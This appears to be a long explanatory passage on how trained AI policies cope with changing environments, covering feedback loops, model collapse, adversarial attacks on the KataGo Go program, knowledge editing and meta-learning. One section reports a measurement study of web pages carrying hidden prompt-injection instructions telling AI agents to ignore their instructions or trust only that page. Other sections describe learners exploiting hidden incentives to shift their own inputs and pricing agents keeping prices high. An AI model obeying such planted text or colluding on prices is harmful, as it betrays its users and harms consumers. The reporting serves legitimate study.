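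A mixture of actions can be locally stable even when sticking to one action would do better. If the mixture encounters both worlds equally often, changing the odds at one stage gains as much in one world as it loses in the other. The advantage of sticking to one action comes from multiplying the chances of survival over several stages, so it disappears if there is only one stage.

The problem is smaller when the policy has little influence on the dynamics. If deployment can move the transition probabilities by at most ε_P from some common reference, a variant of Mandal's algorithm reaches global stability except for an error floor of at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. This bound is very loose for far-sighted agents. With γ = 0.99, the total reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε_P is below about 0.0001. Mandal calls the floor unavoidable, but the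 proof that a gap proportional to ε_P can remain applies only to learners with a limited number of trajectories. The survival chain has a smaller floor, proportional to ε_P², that remains however much data the learner has. Another learning agent can also take the environment's place in the example, even if the rules of the game never change.

### Learners that gain by shifting their own inputs

A recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They tested whether learners would exploit such shifts when designers intended the learners to optimize only the current step.

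In one test, an agent could cooperate, which lowered its reward by half a point immediately but raised it by a full point in the next round. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should never cooperate, and agents trained with a standard method almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, although the reward was unchanged. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round scored better, so population-based training copied them. A similar test in supervised learning gave the same result, with models mispredicting one quantity to make another easier to predict later.

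This can happen without an outer procedure. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even though it ignored future rewards. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefits of having cooperated earlier. The algorithm credited those benefits to the current action.

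Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them and left if they disliked it. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when accuracy was lower. The researchers built the change in interests into the simulation, so the result is evidence about how training methods behave when they can influence users, not about how easily real readers change.

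Their remedy was to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited the next learner to use that copy. Rotation nearly eliminated the behaviour in most of the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Text written by earlier models

Language models affect their own training data when their output ends up on the web and developers train later models on it. Hardt treats this as another feedback loop with a stable signal. Let P* be the distribution of real text, P(t) the current model's distribution and λ the share of the next training set that the current model wrote. With unlimited data and a perfect fit,

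P(t+1) − P* = λ(P(t) − P*).

If 90 per cent of the text is generated, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, and after 22 rounds a tenth of the original error is left. The error still vanishes if the share of real text shrinks slowly over time, for example as 1/t, but if it shrinks as fast as 1/t², some error remains permanently.

If all the text is generated, the formula predicts no change, but it leaves out sampling. A finite sample of generated text may lack a rare phrase, so the next model has no example to learn it from. Hardt cites earlier studies in which repeated training on generated text lost part of the original distribution, and others in which fresh or accumulated real text stabilized the loop.

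Developers who keep all their old data also keep the output of earlier, worse models. Hardt shows that this makes convergence much slower. If a tenth of each new batch is real text, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. If developers start with real text and add only generated text, the distribution of the pooled data does not change.

These results assume that P* doesn't change. Retained real text keeps a model close to the world as it was when people wrote that text, so the loop can be stable while the model falls further out of date.

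### When retraining settles and when it chases its own tail

The right response to drift depends on its source. Training on all past data can stabilise a feedback loop caused by the model, but if the world is changing for other reasons, it fills the training set with outdated cases. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment to distinguish these two sources of drift. The experiment gives incoming cases an arbitrary pattern of predictions and reverses the pattern at regular intervals. If a type of case becomes more common whenever it receives a particular prediction, the predictions are probably causing the drift, because outside causes would not follow the pattern. In simulations without any such effect, the method raised a false alarm in 0 to 20 per cent of runs. It often missed weak feedback when the intervals were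 short, and it became less sensitive as more cases received the ordinary model's predictions instead. A bank could hardly use it on real loan decisions, since some applicants would receive arbitrary predictions.

When the model causes all the drift and each round of retraining shrinks the remaining distance, the need to retrain eventually ends. If each round halves the distance, seven rounds remove 99 per cent of it. If each round removes only 5 per cent, this takes 90 rounds, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each round. If the distance does not shrink, deploying each new model makes it outdated, and retraining more often only speeds up the cycle. A penalty or a mixture of models can stop the cycle in many prediction problems, but mixtures do not always work for policies that change the dynamics, as the survival chain shows.

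If the environment also keeps changing for reasons other than the policy, the need to retrain does not end. Hardt shows that when the policy's own effect on the environment is weak enough, the influence of the initial model still fades with repeated retraining. If conditions repeat with the seasons, the retrained models settle into a cycle, but if conditions change arbitrarily, there may be no fixed model for them to approach.

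## When other learning systems change the world

Other learning systems are a common source of change that may never settle. A delivery company's routing program sends vans onto the same roads as its competitors' programs, and a seller's profits depend on the prices set by other sellers' programs. When one program updates, conditions change for all the others, even though the roads and the customers are the same as before.

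Suppose two agents, A and B, act in the same environment. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when A takes action a and B takes action b, and let π_B(b | s) be the probability that B takes action b in state s. If A treats B as part of its surroundings, A faces the dynamics

T_A(s′ | s, a) = the sum over all b of π_B(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b).

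T stays the same as long as the rules do, but T_A can change whenever B's policy does. B's update is therefore drift for A, whose response in turn causes drift for B. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes five ways to handle this drift. A learner can ignore it, forget old data, prepare for a particular kind of opponent, build a model of the opponent, or allow for an opponent that is also modelling the learner.

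Some systems only adapt alongside a policy. A rival seller that cuts its price to win customers may harm a pricing program without looking for its weaknesses, and the program may even gain if the rival raises its price. Other systems search for situations that a particular policy handles badly. In Amos's notation, such an opponent moves p(x) towards the situations where the policy's loss is largest. A flaw that loses 100 points in one situation in a million lowers the average score by 0.0001 points, but if an opponent can create that situation at will, the policy loses the full 100 points every time.

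### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best reply is always to play paper, which beats rock and loses to scissors, for an average of ½ − ¼ = 0.25 a round. If a policy learns this reply and is then frozen, and the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the policy loses 1 every round, which cancels the average gain from four rounds before the switch.

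A player who chooses each move a third of the time earns 0 on average against any opponent, because every move the opponent makes wins, loses and ties equally often.

| Policy | Against the original opponent | Against constant scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |
| Uniform mix | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss each round between the two | 0.125 | −0.5 |

The uniform mix is this game's Nash equilibrium policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy also guarantees a minimum average result, called the value of the game. This guarantee holds against every possible opponent, so it remains valid when the opponent changes. However, the policy may fail to exploit weak play. Against constant scissors, a retrained policy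 would play rock and win every round, while the uniform mix would still average 0.

The guarantee depends on the rules. If a win with rock started to pay 2, an opponent who always played rock would win an average of ⅓ per round against the uniform mix. The new equilibrium would be to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each.

In rock-paper-scissors, retraining against the latest opponent does not lead to the equilibrium. Suppose A plays paper and B plays rock, and they take turns switching to the move that beats the other's current one. B switches to scissors, A to rock, B to paper, A to scissors, B to rock and A to paper. After these six updates, both players are back where they started. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that interactions between adaptive agents can produce feedback loops and chaos, which an analysis of equilibria alone can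 miss.

### More players and shared interests

With three players, an equilibrium policy can lose its value even if the rules stay the same. Suppose each player shows heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, each earns 0 on average and none can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But two learning systems can change together. If they start to match each other's choices, the third player, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 a round. If the pair's shared choice is also random, no other policy would do better for the third player.

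Shared interests cause a different problem because there may be several equilibria. Driving on the left was a good policy in Sweden until the country changed sides in September 1967, after which it was dangerous. Both conventions are equilibria because each driver does best by following the one that everyone else follows. Pricing has many more equilibria. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the theory of repeated games, sellers can sustain anything from nearly competitive to nearly monopoly prices, but the theory does not show which outcome a given set of learning programs will reach. Stability results for policies that change their environment are similarly limited, since Mandal proves global stability with many players only for games in which a single function tracks every player's gains.

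### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, one player wins and the other loses, so an equilibrium policy would be safe against any opponent. Programs approach such a policy through self-play, where a network trains on games against itself. Idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but real training may stop short of one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how far short it stops by training opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest public Go program. These opponents could query KataGo's network but not see its weights.

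Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule added. This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

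The ring attack took 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacker was weak at Go and lost to human amateurs, so the results among KataGo, the attacker and humans form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors.

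KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions typical of the ring attack. By May 2023 the original attacker had lost all 50 games against the new network, even when the network searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the exercise with later networks, after KataGo's developers had added more ring-attack positions.

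| KataGo network | Positions examined per move | Games won by a newly trained ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The last three rows show that each retrained network was still open to a variant of the same attack. The attackers had different amounts of training, so we can't tell from these rows whether KataGo was becoming safer. A different attack, which tricked KataGo into giving away two stones, beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games when it searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when it searched more.

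Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of their own, alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and a new attacker against the latest KataGo. Each version of KataGo usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds if it searched at least a little. But the last attacker won 42 per cent of games against the last KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train that KataGo, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, did not remove the weakness either.

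An attacker needs only a fraction of the computation that went into training the whole program. But in the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Retraining against a known attack takes little computation, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure.

The rules of Go did not change in these experiments, and the frozen networks had their weaknesses from the start. The weaknesses were part of the amortization gap. They had almost no effect on results while opponents played ordinary Go, but the networks lost most games once an opponent steered play towards these weaknesses.

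### Pricing agents

Bichler and colleagues simulated a market in which two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets all the customers. One seller used a language model, which received a summary of recent results every 25 rounds and chose how often to charge each price. The other used one of four standard learning algorithms. Over 2,000 rounds, the language model took 71 to 72 per cent of total profit on average against each algorithm, mainly by undercutting. The standard algorithms adapted slowly. When they played each other, most pairs eventually settled at competitive prices, but this typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds if neither could learn from the other's prices.

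The advantage did not hold against every algorithm. One algorithm used its rival's prices to work out what every other price would have earned. Over 300 rounds, it took 71 per cent of the profit against a differently configured language model, which set a new price every round and saw the full history of both sellers' prices. Two copies of this language model kept prices high, whereas two copies of the model that updated every 25 rounds drove prices down to nearly the competitive level.

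In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the prices set by the same kind of agent varied widely with the number of sellers. Two language-model agents told to maximize long-run profit charged 22 per cent above the competitive price. The markup was 36 per cent with three such agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. When a Q-learning program replaced one of the two agents, prices were 2 per cent above the competitive level if the program was frozen and 8 per cent if it kept learning. A pricing policy fitted to one set of competitors may therefore do badly when a new seller enters or an existing one changes its software.

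These studies measured prices and profits in simulations, so any effect on real markets is an inference. Keppo and colleagues note that companies have begun to use language models for pricing, and that Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares, but these deployments are too recent for much public data to exist. The best field evidence concerns older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This difference supports the interpretation that the programs had learned to avoid competing with each other, but the study measured margins, so that remains an inference.

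### Websites that address AI agents

Some website owners now add text meant for the AI systems that read their pages. Often this text is an instruction to ignore the system's existing instructions and do something else, which is called indirect prompt injection. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from an October 2025 crawl, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of these instructions and checked the matches. They confirmed 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. In the crawl itself, about one page in 120,000 contained them. About 70 per cent of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

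Many of the instructions were meant to protect content or expose automated visitors, for example by telling them to return random numbers. Others promoted the site, in one case by telling models to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and to trust no other. The researchers inferred these motives from the wording. It is also safe to infer that the spread of AI agents caused the change, since the instructions would serve little purpose if no AI system read them.

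Khodayari and Acharya separately measured the effect on agents in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Smaller models followed the planted instructions in up to 8 per cent of trials when they received a page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. Most web pages are unchanged, and the altered ones usually fail to redirect a model. An agent that visits thousands of pages may still be redirected by a few.

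Google ran a similar search on several versions of the same web archive and found 32 per cent more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google infers that attackers are becoming more interested in such attacks, although most of what it found looked like simple experiments or pranks. A few people may be responsible for the increase, because Khodayari and Acharya found as many as 2,180 instructions on a single host.

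### AI-assisted cyberattacks

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks using autonomous AI tools. Attackers used tools built to help organizations test their own defences to break into systems and disrupt services. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, they exploited old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, rather than new flaws. The centre warned that AI tools could find in minutes a weakness that might otherwise go unnoticed for years.

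An old login page with a weak password was once a modest risk to a company, because an attacker had to find the page and try passwords on it. The risk is higher now, even if the company's systems and security policy haven't changed, because searching takes less effort. Most targets of these attacks are ordinary computer networks rather than AI systems, but a defence that relies on a frozen model to recognize attacks faces the same change.

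The reported rise is based on incidents that organizations brought to the centre, and it is harder to establish how much of it AI caused. The rise coincided with the release of free attack tools, which is consistent with AI being a cause, but organizations may also have become more alert to such attacks. The centre's annual figures stop at the end of August, before the autumn rise, so they cannot show what caused it. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 337 incidents that needed the centre's support in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. For the year before, TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) gives 429 incidents, nearly half of them nationally significant. If the centre counted both years the same way, serious incidents were falling before the rise.

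## How a stale policy becomes an incoherent one

A stale policy can be perfectly coherent. The heating controller that still runs the burner for about two minutes per degree after the insulation has decayed is wrong on every cold morning, but a single belief about the building explains everything it does. Freezing a policy keeps its answers as they were, so answers that fitted together at the end of training still fit together years later. (Drift in the inputs may bring up new situations where they never did.)

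An agent can become incoherent when some parts of it change and others do not. Retraining on recent data mostly changes its answers to cases the data cover, and may leave related answers as they were. An agent may also learn that something has changed, and report it correctly when asked, while its stored responses stay the same.

### A cycle of dated preferences

Suppose an agent trades three items, A, B and C, whose values drift. Each month it learns only from the comparisons that come up.

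| Month | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Preferences learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 8 | 6 | A over B, A over C |
| March | 10 | 8 | 7 | B over C |
| June | 5 | 6 | 8 | C over A |

Every lesson was right at the time, but by the end of June the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it holds C and each swap costs a fee of 0.1. It swaps C for B, then B for A, then A for C. It now has the item it started with, is 0.3 poorer, and would make the same swaps again. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

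An agent that stopped learning in March would rank A over B over C. This ranking is coherent, but by June it is the reverse of the correct one. Starting with C, the agent would pay two fees to trade an item worth 8 for A, which is worth 5, for a total loss of 3.2. The agent with circular preferences would need eleven trips round the loop to lose more. The coherent agent loses more at first, but its loss stops growing once it reaches A, whereas the circular agent loses 0.3 a round for as long as the offers continue.

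The June lesson also made the agent more accurate. All three stored comparisons had been wrong for June's values, and the lesson corrected one of them.

### Habits in rats and people

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested whether an animal's actions keep up with changes in what it wants. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type regardless of what they did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food from the lever and the others an aversion to the free food. In the final test the lever produced nothing, so the rats could not find out by pressing that the food was now unpleasant. Rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others, so they must have learned what the lever produced, and not just to press it.

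*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a 1982 study in which Adams gave rats either 100 or 500 rewarded presses before devaluing the food for some of them. After devaluation, the rats with 100 presses pressed less, but those with 500 pressed just as much whether or not the food had lost its value. No single set of preferences explains why an animal would avoid a food and also work for it.

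Klossek and colleagues found that the form of training matters too. They had 42 children aged three and four touch pictures of two butterflies on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. Half the children saw both butterflies at once and chose between them, while the rest saw one at a time. The researchers then made one cartoon less appealing by showing its clips over and over. In a test without any clips, the children who had practised choosing favoured the butterfly for the other cartoon. The rest showed no such preference, although both groups had seen about ten clips of each cartoon during training.

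Later work with rats also shows that long training doesn't always produce habits. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed, and the rats' sensitivity to the reward's value appeared to grow with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had just had free access to alcohol pressed less for it even after at least 100 training sessions.

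The evidence in people is weaker. In a 2009 study of 31 people, Tricomi and colleagues reported that those who had practised pressing keys for snacks for three days were less likely to stop pressing after eating their fill of a snack than those who had practised for one day. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues then ran five experiments, two of them with the same task, and extra training did not make habits stronger in any of them (*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, 2018).

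People who keep pressing for a devalued reward may still want it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that someone who is full may want to keep a snack for later. They used money instead of food, and turned one of two rewards into a loss. Among 107 participants, three days of training produced no more habitual pressing than one day. The 36 people who adjusted least also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did, which suggests that some had missed or misunderstood the change. Behaviour that looks incoherent to an experimenter may therefore make sense given what the person believes.

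*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023) reports some evidence of habits in people using a phone app. They could open the app whenever they liked to dig for gold worth real money. On one day a message announced that the warehouse was full, so further digging could only lose money. People who had used the app for longer reduced their visits less. However, an index of how far each person adjusted barely differed, averaging 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training.

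Old responses are easier to see when people have to act fast. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (2023) describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practised matching four keys to four images 4,000 times and another group about 40 times. The researchers then swapped the keys assigned to two of the images. When time was short, the heavily trained group pressed the old keys more often. When people had more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups did not differ.

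In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same 1,440 training trials over six days. One group then had to change some of its responses. When they had 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they were right 64 per cent of the time on the changed items and 89 per cent on the unchanged ones, and the gap narrowed when they had longer. The other group learned that one reward had lost its value and had to stop responding for it. They held back about 83 per cent of the time even at the shortest interval. An old response can stay in memory after a person has learned a new rule, but in these tasks people could usually override it in less than a second.

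### Language models with one new fact

Knowledge editing changes what a language model answers about a fact without retraining the whole model, usually by adjusting a small part of its weights. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested whether an edited model also changes its answers about related facts that depend on the edited one. If Lionel Messi moves from a team in Paris to one in Miami, for example, his league and country of residence should change too. They counted only edits that had worked and questions whose supporting facts the model already knew, so failures could not be due to the model lacking those facts.

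The editing methods ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged 38 to 66 per cent on these tests, depending on the model. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights, worked better. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points.

Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures for each of three models. The models had repeated their original answers in only 20 to 27 per cent of these cases. In the rest, they avoided answering, gave a wrong name or produced unrelated text. Editing had therefore left some answers out of date and damaged others.

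*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses questions that require a chain of facts, such as who is married to the British prime minister. After an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak, the answer should change too. The table gives the results for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

| Edits | Method | New facts recalled | Chain questions right before editing | Chain questions right after editing |
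|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | MEMIT | 96.2% | 40.5% | 7.0% |
| Real changes | MEMIT | 100% | 34.3% | 0.3% |
| Real changes | MEND | 99.0% | 34.3% | 16.0% |

The scores before editing count the old answers as right, and the scores after editing count the new ones. For the invented facts, Zhong and colleagues kept only edits that changed the final answer, so the unedited model would have scored close to zero on the new answers. The edits therefore raised the model's accuracy about the changed world from almost nothing to 96 per cent on the facts themselves and 7 per cent on the chain questions. But its answers to the two kinds of question no longer agreed. Before editing, it could name the old prime minister and his wife, and afterwards it usually named the new prime minister but not his wife.

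Zhong and colleagues also tried leaving the weights frozen and storing the new facts in a separate list. The model broke each question into steps and checked each step against the list. GPT-J answered 85.9 per cent of the chain questions about real changes when the list covered one test case at a time, but 30.7 per cent when it covered all 1,868. The larger GPT-3.5's score fell much less, from 91.1 to 85.5 per cent.

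More recent methods have narrowed the gap without closing it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL, after editing with ROME, answered 61.5 per cent of direct questions about the new facts and 12.5 per cent of chain questions. Its explanation is that ROME changes where the network stores a fact but not the pathways through which the network uses it. A method that edits those pathways as well reduced the difference from 49 points to about 25. *EngramEdit* (2026) puts new facts into a memory that the model consults as it works. When the model reasoned step by step, it answered nearly three times as many chain questions as with the best rival method. (Whether longer reasoning makes models more coherent in general is a separate question.)

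*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) returns to training, embedding each new fact in a story and training the model on questions where the fact is one step towards the answer. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B, both much larger than GPT-J, used new facts substantially better after this training. Each update takes more computation because the model learns some of the fact's consequences along with the fact itself.

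Scores on MQuAKE can overstate progress. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) found that the new fact contains the final answer in 1,852 of the roughly 3,000 cases in one version of the test. A model could get these right by repeating the fact without following the chain of reasoning.

### Is incoherence only a symptom?

One could object that the agent's real problem is inaccuracy and that incoherence is only a sign of it. The trading example partly supports this. If all three stored preferences matched present values, A would be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, which is impossible, so a loop proves that at least one preference is wrong. In June, swapping C for B loses 2 units of value, swapping B for A loses 1, and swapping A for C gains 3, so the net loss from each loop is just the fees. Correcting either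 of the outdated preferences would break the loop.

Developers who improve accuracy still need to check coherence. Perfect accuracy would guarantee coherence, but a partial gain in accuracy can destroy it, as happened with the June lesson and the edits to GPT-J. A developer who counted correct comparisons would rate the agent with the loop higher than the one frozen in March, even though a patient trader could take more from the looping agent.

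Incoherence is also easier to detect. An agent can find a loop by comparing its own preferences, without knowing what anything is worth in June, but it needs new information about the world to discover that a coherent ranking is backwards. A contradiction is useful evidence that something has gone out of date, but a lack of contradictions proves little, since the March ranking has none.

### When an inconsistency costs something

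An agent whose preferences form a loop loses money only when it is offered trades that follow the loop. A trader who knows about the loop can offer B to an agent holding C, then A, then C, and collect a fee each time. The agent also loses money when offers arrive at random. Whichever item it holds, it prefers exactly one of the other two, so it accepts half of the offers and loses an average of 0.05 per offer. In this small example, a deliberate opponent only doubles the rate of loss.

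With more items, the agent may seldom act on all of its conflicting preferences. If it is offered a fourth item that it prefers to the other three, it will take that item and never return to the loop. Random offers may therefore do little harm, but an opponent can keep the loop going by withholding the fourth item. The attacks on KataGo similarly steered games towards positions that ordinary play rarely reached.

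The loss also depends on whether the agent notices the loop. An agent with a one in five chance of noticing on each trip makes five trips on average and loses 1.5, less than half of what the coherent March agent loses. Noticing requires some record of earlier choices, which the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues lacked, and enough time to use it. People in the swapped-key experiments had just learned the new rule but still pressed the old keys when they had to hurry.

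Some contradictions are harmless enough to leave alone, and for an agent with limited memory that may even be the best choice. For example, an assistant might have the new prime minister's name in its weights but still give the previous one's spouse. This doesn't matter to a user who asks only for the name, but a user who asks it to address an invitation to the couple will get one that names the wrong spouse.

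### Coherence bought once

A policy that training has made coherent stays coherent if it is frozen, but it becomes outdated as the environment changes. Updating only the answers that have visibly failed makes the policy more accurate but may make those answers inconsistent with the rest. To keep the policy both accurate and coherent, developers must also update whatever else depends on what changed, and repeat this each time the environment changes.

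The amount of work this takes depends on the change. Cohen and colleagues call the number of facts that an edit affects its severity. A newly discovered sibling of the musician Prince would alter a few facts about one family, while moving Rome from Italy to France would alter facts about every building in the city. The consequences of a change are also not always clear. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists unknown consequences among twelve unsolved problems in the field. For instance, the change of country alone does not determine whether the Romans would start speaking French.

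Developers can reduce some of this work by storing facts that change often outside the weights, so that one correction applies to every later answer that looks the fact up. But the agent then has to work out the fact's consequences each time it answers, which is the computation amortization was supposed to avoid.

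## Adapting at decision time: context and deliberation

A policy with frozen weights can still change its behaviour if its inputs contain information about what has changed in the environment. Often no sensor measures the change directly, but its effects appear in other observations. If an hour of heating used to warm the office by three degrees and now warms it by two, a controller with data from the last few mornings can infer that the insulation has decayed and run the burner for longer.

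### Drift as a hidden state

Let z be the feature of the world that changes, such as the condition of the insulation. The agent cannot observe z, but it can keep a belief b, which gives a probability for each possible value of z, and revise b after every observation. If z keeps changing according to the same rule, the drift is in effect part of a larger, stationary environment, so a policy that maps x and b to an action can stay fixed while z changes.

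Suppose a gambling machine has two arms. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after each pull they may swap with probability h. Let p be the learner's probability that the left arm is currently the better one. If the learner pulls the left arm and wins, the odds p/(1 − p) are multiplied by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and if it loses, they are divided by 4. The learner then allows for a possible swap:

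new p = (1 − h)p + h(1 − p).

A loss on one arm is exactly as informative as a win on the other, so the learner never has to pull the worse-looking arm just to gather information. Its best choice is always the arm more likely to be the good one.

With h = 0, confidence has no upper limit. After 50 straight wins, a learner that started with no preference needs 51 straight losses before it prefers the other arm. Allowing for swaps limits confidence, because the arms could have swapped since the last pull.

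| Swap probability the learner assumes | Confidence after a long run of wins | After one loss | After two losses | After three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.7% | 94.0% | 79.0% | 48.6% |
| 0.1 | 87.2% | 60.3% | 32.0% | Has already switched |

A learner that expects a swap once in a hundred pulls therefore switches arms after at most three losses in a row, and one that expects a swap once in ten pulls switches after at most two. Each rule suits the swap rate the learner expects. If swaps are rare, the second learner gives up a good arm too easily, since a good arm loses twice in a row 4 per cent of the time but three times in a row only 0.8 per cent. The first learner stays too long with a bad arm if swaps are frequent.

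A trained policy's weights encode an assumed value of h. The policy adapts to swaps, but its way of adapting becomes outdated if swaps become more or less frequent. Training on machines with many different values of h could teach the policy to infer h from experience as well. It would then depend on the range of values in training and on h not changing in some new way.

### Networks trained to track change

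In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary neural networks can learn this kind of tracking. The networks read sequences of 256 zeros and ones, predicting the next digit at each step. The probability of a one stayed constant for a while, then jumped to a new value without any signal. Training on many such sequences is meta-learning, in which a network learns a procedure for learning. After training, the weights stayed fixed, so the network could adapt its predictions only through its memory of the current sequence.

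The researchers chose patterns of jumps for which they could compute the best possible predictions. Several types of network, including transformers, the design behind most language models, made predictions very close to these. When the jumps came at regular intervals, the networks learned the timing and did as well as a predictor that knew in advance when each jump would happen. Genewein and colleagues prove that a network without memory, however large, cannot in general match the best predictor, because the same current input requires different predictions after different histories.

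The networks had also learned the pattern of jumps in their training data. In one training set, the probability had a 50% chance of changing at the midpoint of the sequence, then the same chance of changing at the midpoint of each half, and so on. When the researchers tested these networks on sequences where the probability changed after stretches of random length, the predictions were no longer optimal, and the networks that had fitted the training pattern best seemed to decline most. Performance also declined on sequences longer than those in training, although it stayed reasonably good up to 4,096 digits. The data were simple enough for the researchers to compare the networks exactly with the optimum.

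Training on a wider range of tasks makes it less likely that a change falls outside that range. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2023 project that trained agents on 25 billion distinct tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds. The agents adapted to new tasks within tens or hundreds of seconds of interaction, with their weights fixed. Another study generated up to 17 million tasks by scrambling images of handwritten digits and their labels. Its networks learned a general procedure only if they were large enough and the tasks varied enough. Such training takes a great deal of computation, all of it before the first decision.

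### Checking whether the world has changed

Unusually, every pull of the two-armed machine gives equally good information about both arms. Suppose instead that an agent chooses each day between a room that always pays 4 and a room that paid 2 when the agent last tried it. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone has since raised the second room's payment to 10. Its expected payment is now 2.8, so an agent that considers only today never chooses it. Over ten days, always taking the first room earns 40. Trying the second room on the first day and then choosing the better room earns 100 if the payment has risen and 38 if it has not, for an average of 44.2.

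An agent that takes this into account plans over its own future beliefs as well as over the state of the world. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to do this approximately. A network turns the agent's history into a belief about which environment it is in, and a planner simulates possible futures from the current state and belief. On two tasks, a small grid world with uncertain rewards and a search for the best value of a function, agents learned from less data and in less time when the planner had more computation.

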